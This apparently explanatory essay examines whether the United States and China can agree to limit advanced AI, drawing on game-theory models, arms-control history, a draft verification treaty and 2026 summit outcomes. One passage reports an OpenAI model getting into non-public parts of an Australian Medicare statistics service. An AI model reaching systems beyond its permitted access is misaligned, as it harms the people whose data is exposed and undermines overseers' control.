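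Even the danger of inspection is partly a matter of opinion. In the 1980s Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing opposition to missile inspections, in part because they decided that their armed forces were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman argue that this reassessment and a less intrusive American proposal helped the two sides reach a deal.

The most important belief is about what the winner would gain. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States and China are competing mainly for an advantage that no rival could match. If leaders came to think that AI would spread quickly and give nobody a lasting lead, they would be less tempted to race, and the repeated game would resume.

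They might also come to see winning as dangerous in itself. Suppose a safe victory is worth 20, but losing control of the AI is worth −20. If the chance of losing control is *q*, then racing against a rival who holds back is worth

20(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 20 − 40*q*.

Mutual restraint is worth 3, so racing is worth less than restraint once *q*, the chance of disaster, is above about 43%. At Christiano's estimate of 50%, each government would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and they would mainly need to reassure each other. But if one government put the risk at 50% and the other at 20%, the second would still expect racing to be worth 12, four times as much as restraint.

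## The case that rivals can still agree on limits

Trust achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can be enough to prevent a race that might end in disaster for everyone.

### The stag hunt

The earlier payoffs were 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the other side races. If racing by either government or both creates a 30% chance of a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by 10, the expected loss is 3, which we subtract from every payoff except the one for mutual restraint.

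| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 2 | −2 |

A government whose rival holds back now gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since neither government gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a government whose rival races gets −2 by racing too and −3 by holding back.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of people hunting a deer. They will catch it only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can run off after a passing hare. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that both fear and greed lead players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas only fear does in a stag hunt. Each hunter would stay if they were sure the others would too, so the game is also called the assurance game.

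What each side believes about the other now decides the outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 6*p* − 3 and racing 4*p* − 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. If the chance of disaster is *q* instead of 30%, restraint is better when

*p* > 1 / (10*q* − 1).

If the chance of disaster is 50%, as Christiano estimates, a government needs only 25% confidence that its rival will show restraint to justify doing the same. If the chance is 25%, it needs 67% confidence. At 20% or less, no amount of trust is enough, because racing alone is at least as good for the government as mutual restraint.

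Racing as a precaution can also be self-defeating, since it gives the rival a reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as one reason that racing is not in a country's own interest.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the greater this advantage, the more dangerous the race. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, which would give its developers little time to learn how to control it.

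Their own example shows how a government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build its own.

### When shared danger fails to stop a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win. If it would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less bad, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause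 only if the other does too. Under other conditions, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, or both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because cutting corners could then decide the winner.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They expect that to change because fear of losing control is rising among researchers and the public. Public fear, however, is only indirect evidence of what governments believe. Two members of the team also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

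*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for races in which the winner takes nearly everything. In its model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AI early, even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Similarly, in the payoffs above, when the other side races, a government suffers the expected loss of 3 whatever it does, so that loss has no bearing on its decision. Shared danger restrains a government only if it thinks its own choice affects whether the disaster happens.

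Staying out of a race can be the better choice, even when a rival is already racing. In the table, joining a race gains a government 1 point, so it should stay out if joining would raise the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes a model in which one side's safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself. With some plausible-looking numbers, the careful side does best by putting everything into safety while its rival puts everything into speed. Grace considers her models flawed in many ways and uses them to show that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice.

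### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

We can't learn from models how frightened governments will behave, but the Cold War offers some evidence. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and people around the world began to demand an end to testing.

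The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

Inspection was the main obstacle. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later considered as few as five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and then none. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

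The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union more eager to agree. They solved the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own equipment. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount that negotiators then needed only ten days to reach agreement.

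Radioactive fallout declined towards natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the arms race hardly slowed. President Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and such tests continued for three decades. France and China did not sign the treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible harm had gone, the public put less pressure on governments to ban all testing.

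An AI agreement could go the same way. Governments might ban whatever is easiest to see, such as the largest training runs, and leave companies free to reach the same capabilities by other means.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025) reports that the treaty has 191 members.

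The superpowers could cooperate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because each feared that the other's allies would get the bomb. Washington worried most about China, which by then was quarrelling with Moscow, and Moscow worried about West Germany. In *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The treaty was only part of the reason, since some states gave up because the programmes cost too much or because a nuclear-armed ally promised to defend them.

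The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, although Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left and built a bomb, and the last three review conferences ended without agreement. The most recent ended on 22 May 2026 (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). NTI's *Three Strikes* describes the setting, which included strikes on Iran, Iran's failure to meet its inspection obligations, China's growing arsenal and the expiry of the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia.

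The NPT is a poor model for a first agreement on AI. It let the leading powers keep weapons that they denied to everyone else, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain the leaders first. It is a better model for a later agreement, when Washington and Beijing would share an interest in stopping anyone else from catching up.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Giving up these weapons seemed a small sacrifice because germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. The convention included no routine inspections.

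The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

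Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet bioweapons programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. If his account is right, this was partly a failed stag hunt. The Americans had stopped, but without inspections they could not prove it to people who expected the worst. Greed may also have been a motive, since a secret weapon is more valuable when the other side has none.

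AI resembles biology more than atmospheric testing in that harmless and dangerous work are hard to tell apart. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a dangerous model. An AI ban without inspections would therefore invite the same suspicion of cheating as a ban on biological weapons without them.

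### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the change.

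Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Such violations can be detected in the air even when the factories are hidden. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

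The Montreal Protocol is the least relevant success for AI because it required so little sacrifice. Nobody had to give up refrigerators, and CFCs had no great military value. Its trade restrictions are a more useful precedent. They made it costly for countries to stay out, and governments could do the same by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept limits on AI.

### Technologies that societies have declined

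Societies also hold back without treaties. Grace argues that they turn down tempting technologies all the time, including nuclear power, human cloning and the genetic modification of children. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, even though such work might give a country a competitive advantage. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures often adopted similar rules, which suggests to Grace that rivals can hold back for the same reasons without signing anything.

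She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has studied three cases of restraint in pursuing valuable technologies. One is geoengineering, which could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost about a thousandth as large. Another is nuclear power, where safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies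 from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, and to regulators who are blamed for disasters but get little credit for successes.

It is unclear how tempted anyone was to pursue the technologies in these cases. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, and the health benefits of nuclear power go to people who never pay for them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. Companies that sell AI, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many of the other supposed cases, including most of Grace's, only as plausible examples that the organization has not investigated.

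Weapons provide some of the strongest evidence against the idea that rivals can agree on limits. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built atomic bombs after the United States did, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme despite a treaty that banned it. Maas replies that states have also abandoned weapons, such as radioactive "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. However, some of these would have been useless or too expensive, and it is often hard to tell whether states abandoned a weapon because of danger, cost or internal politics.

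AI is itself a counterexample. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including some of the best-known AI researchers, but no leading company paused.

Restraint in one country also does little to reduce a danger that crosses borders. Italy banned nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors, and each country's choice mostly affected itself. With AI, a single dangerous system might harm everyone. AI Impacts concludes that norms and rules as successful as those for nuclear power might still be inadequate for AI.

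### What makes AI easier or harder to limit

Some facts about AI favour an agreement. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and nearly all of them depend on chips from the same few factories. Training takes thousands of these chips, housed in buildings that satellites can photograph and that use as much electricity as a town. Katzke and Futerman think governments could therefore limit superintelligence, even though they could never control AI in general. They would watch the largest projects and leave ordinary civilian AI alone. If these projects were kept in separate buildings from military computers, inspectors could visit without learning many other secrets.

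Other facts make AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. A spy who steals bomb plans still needs uranium or plutonium, but one who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. AI also earns money at every stage of its development, and Maas notes that states found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way.

Better algorithms may be the hardest problem. Each year, developers need only about a third as many calculations as the year before to train a model of a given ability. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of this progress. A limit on computing power therefore becomes less effective every year unless governments keep lowering it, and eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to train a dangerous model.

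### How verification would work

The most detailed plan for dealing with these problems comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

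The United States and China would lead the MIRI agreement and try to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is most likely when rivals are nearly even, and a six-month gap is close to that, so the two governments would probably have to stop together.

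The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation. People could keep using existing models, but companies could no longer train new ones with as much computation as before.

Enforcement would start with a register of chips. So few factories make advanced AI chips that governments could record each new one and follow it to its buyer. Finding the chips already in use would take more work. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their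 chips to a monitored site.

Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking, with fewer visits and fewer exposed secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also discusses limits on the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while a finished model can run on far fewer.

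The treaty would also restrict research into more powerful AI, because such research could reduce the computation needed for a given ability. As a rough calculation, if that computation falls by two-thirds each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. Assuming an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen of them, which the treaty would let anyone keep at home, would finish that run in about a week.

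Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Governments would still have to tell banned research from permitted research, and a country might hide its researchers, as the Soviet Union hid tens of thousands of weapons workers for nearly two decades. A country that persisted in banned work would face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger action to disrupt the work.

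### What remains unproven

In a stag hunt, inspections do not have to catch every cheat. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will comply, and inspectors would catch a violation 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the government can raise its estimate to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 63%.

That is above the 50% it needs when the chance of disaster is 30%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms. But 63% is not enough when the chance of disaster is 25%, and in a prisoner's dilemma, a government would cheat whenever it expected to get away with it.

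Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could find 60% of violations. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chips' software. Companies might also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a system designed to resist very capable AI may be very difficult to build, and that work on some methods must start long before anyone needs them.

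A country could also break the agreement openly. It would still have its chips, so it could restart training quickly and leave the others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend that time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues propose keeping them so that people can still use existing AI. They also acknowledge that under the agreement the United States would lose its lead, secrets might leak, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse.

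The plan may not stay workable for long. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They wanted to stop before anyone built AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control what people did with finished models as well as police training, and controlling use is far more intrusive. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI could automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

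Governments were not worried enough to accept such a treaty when Scher and colleagues wrote theirs, and the researchers do not expect anyone to sign all of it soon. They suggest starting with measures to share information and build confidence, as earlier arms control did, and adding inspections and limits as trust grows.

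## What governments and companies have agreed about AI so far

Governments have taken some of the small steps that Scher and colleagues recommend. Since 2023 they have issued declarations at four AI summits, created two United Nations bodies and opened talks between the United States and China. Companies have also made promises.

We can judge a promise by whom it binds, what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they break it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does fairly well on all four. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections and can report violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. No international agreement limits advanced AI in this way. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024 to protect human rights and democracy, but the treaty exempts national security and sets no limit on how powerful AI may become.

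### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together, but no one could verify whether they had broken that agreement. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test advanced models, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

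The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether it has reached it, and the agreement sets no penalty for a company that continues past that limit.

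At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave more attention to investment and economic opportunity. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused, and so did Britain, which had started the series of summits 15 months earlier. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China joined more than 80 countries and organisations in endorsing a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. It was voluntary and probably attracted so many supporters because it committed them to little.

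### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but are not allowed to tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Assembly scheduled the first two Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

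Neither body can make binding rules, but the panel could help with the loss of shared facts, one of the barriers Wilkinson and colleagues describe. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, helped establish shared facts for the climate treaty that governments signed in 1992, although emissions kept rising. The AI panel's remit excludes military uses, where rivalry is most intense. Any limits on those uses will have to come from the governments with the most capable armed forces, above all the United States and China.

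### The September summit in Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump discussed AI when he visited Beijing in May 2026. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the visit had made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. By July the two governments were planning AI talks for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators believed the Americans wanted these talks because they feared losing their lead. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones.

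Public alarm grew in the weeks before the visit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for stricter regulation. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of spreading fear to help the United States win it.

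On the morning of 24 September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said China felt the same way. The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late the next day, and Xinhua published the Chinese list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. The two texts agree on the main points but differ in some details.

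| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Renaming AI "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | Not among the eight outcomes |

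Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. The name doesn't mean that the dialogue is about machines cleverer than people. But the renaming shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other leaves out of its own account. This happened again in November over something more important.

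The September agreement commits the two governments to talk and to set up a channel, but neither text provides for checks or penalties. The agreement did not change Trump's mind about limits. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, warned that dialogue must not turn into global governance. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

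### What counts as an incident?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in preparatory talks, had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents to report, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

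Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose American officials find Chinese AI agents inside a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Beijing would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and would send a false one to disguise 30% of attacks. If no warning comes, they will put the chance of an accident at

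(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

Now suppose that Chinese officials use a higher threshold and would report only 40% of such accidents. Given their silence, the true chance of an attack is then about 54%, but the Americans would be 87.5% sure of one. With no channel, they would have stayed at 50%. A channel that the two sides understand differently can therefore be worse than none. A written list of reportable incidents would remove much of the danger.

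Governments also have to learn about incidents before they can report them. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until it learned of the breach, and the September texts do not require companies to report such incidents quickly.

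Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two sides start by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even that.

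### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange they had promised for that month. IANS had taken the promise to mean the leaders' own meeting.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after their summit that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that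 Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention guardrails, and the action plan it mentions is for the whole relationship between the two countries rather than for AI specifically.

The most important news came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how far because his wording changed. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. An AI-guided drone that chooses its own target might violate the first version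 but comply with the other two.

Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed in private, or he may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent interpreted generously. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Even a clear written version would be difficult to check, because inspectors would have to examine the software that armies use to give orders, which is among the last things any government would show a rival. "Involvement" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who spends a few seconds approving a list of targets that a machine has drawn up. Both leaders give up little by making the promise, because few rulers want a computer to start a war without them. That makes the promise easier to keep,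 but keeping it is also little evidence that they would accept limits that put them at a disadvantage.

### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced its new rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The rule took effect three days later, on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier.

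The strictest new AI rule in the week of the summit was the chip rule, which the United States imposed to hold China back. It does much better on the four questions than anything the two leaders agreed. It requires the companies that supply computing power to get a licence, the Commerce Department checks that they comply, and American law provides for fines and prison sentences.

Bessent saw no conflict between competing and keeping people in charge of military decisions. He has a point, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated safety measures throughout the Cold War while trying to outdo each other. But he also said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using. If each government believes its own lead keeps it safe, talks about accidents will not persuade either to slow down.

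### What one company can do alone

Companies can act without a treaty. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI was also scaling back its AI development. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The American government asks for relatively little. An order Trump signed in June lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

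Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, while Anthropic works on security and alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also hold back general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues.

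In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled Anthropic's training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is between eight and twelve hours for each week Anthropic waits.

A simplified race shows why so little of the delay is left. Suppose the company that pauses is ahead of its nearest rival by *g* days and stops for *d* days. The date on which somebody first builds the dangerous system then moves back by

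min(*d*, *g*),

meaning whichever number is smaller. A company that is five days ahead and stops for 42 gives the world five extra days. Then its rival gets there first, and the other 37 days only leave the careful company further behind. If it was not in the lead to begin with, the world gains nothing. In Anthropic's case, the smaller-scale research that continues during the pause probably reduces the effect further.

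A pause moves the date back further when more companies join. If all of them stopped for six weeks, the date would move back by the full six weeks. If every American company stopped and China's did not, the delay could be no longer than the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. A country acting alone can therefore gain far more time than a company can, but only until its lead runs out.

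Anthropic may achieve some things that a count of days leaves out. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the next model, and fixing a fault before training is better than discovering it afterwards. If Anthropic's own model would have caused a disaster, a delay that makes it safer could be worth much more than three days. The announcement also shows other companies that a leading developer can survive a six-week pause. But it binds only Anthropic, which decides for itself whether it has done enough and can start training again whenever it likes.

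### First steps or just talk?

Hopeful observers of the US-China talks put more weight on the routine contacts that may follow than on what the leaders said. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thinks this emphasis on lower-level officials and crisis management could help good relations outlast the personal warmth between the two presidents. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a precedent. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis of the previous year had given them a reason to want both, so the hotline may have done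 little to bring about the treaty.

Sceptics can point to the leaders' stated aims, such as Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because they believe in AI's competitive value.

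The sceptics are right so far about the race itself. Nothing Trump and Xi announced in 2026 would stop a company from training a larger model or slow it down. The incident channel should be judged differently, because it is meant to keep an accident from becoming a war. It could do that while the race continues at full speed, and might even be most useful then. But it needs staff, agreed thresholds and some practice before anyone can rely on it.

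The two leaders expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to discuss. The host government opposes having the G20 govern AI, which makes a broad agreement on limits unlikely, but the two countries could still settle how the channel will work.

Friendly statements are weak evidence of restraint even if AI is a stag hunt, where both governments would prefer to hold back together. In the payoffs used earlier, a government that has secretly decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and −2 if its rival races too. It therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest government does, and its rival cannot tell the two apart by their promises. Actions that a cheat would avoid are more informative. If Beijing or Washington used the new channel to report an embarrassing failure in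 one of its secret projects, the other would learn more about its intentions than it has from three summits.

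## The case that attention to AGI takes effort away from present harms

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is for emergencies between states. It will not help someone jailed or denied medical care because of a faulty program. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have argued that both fear of advanced AI and excitement about it leave such people with too little help. They make different versions of this argument, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

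### The argument since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Four of that paper's authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. But they complained that it ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and falsehood, and power was collecting in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

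They also disliked the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". They thought such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for its makers' decisions. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

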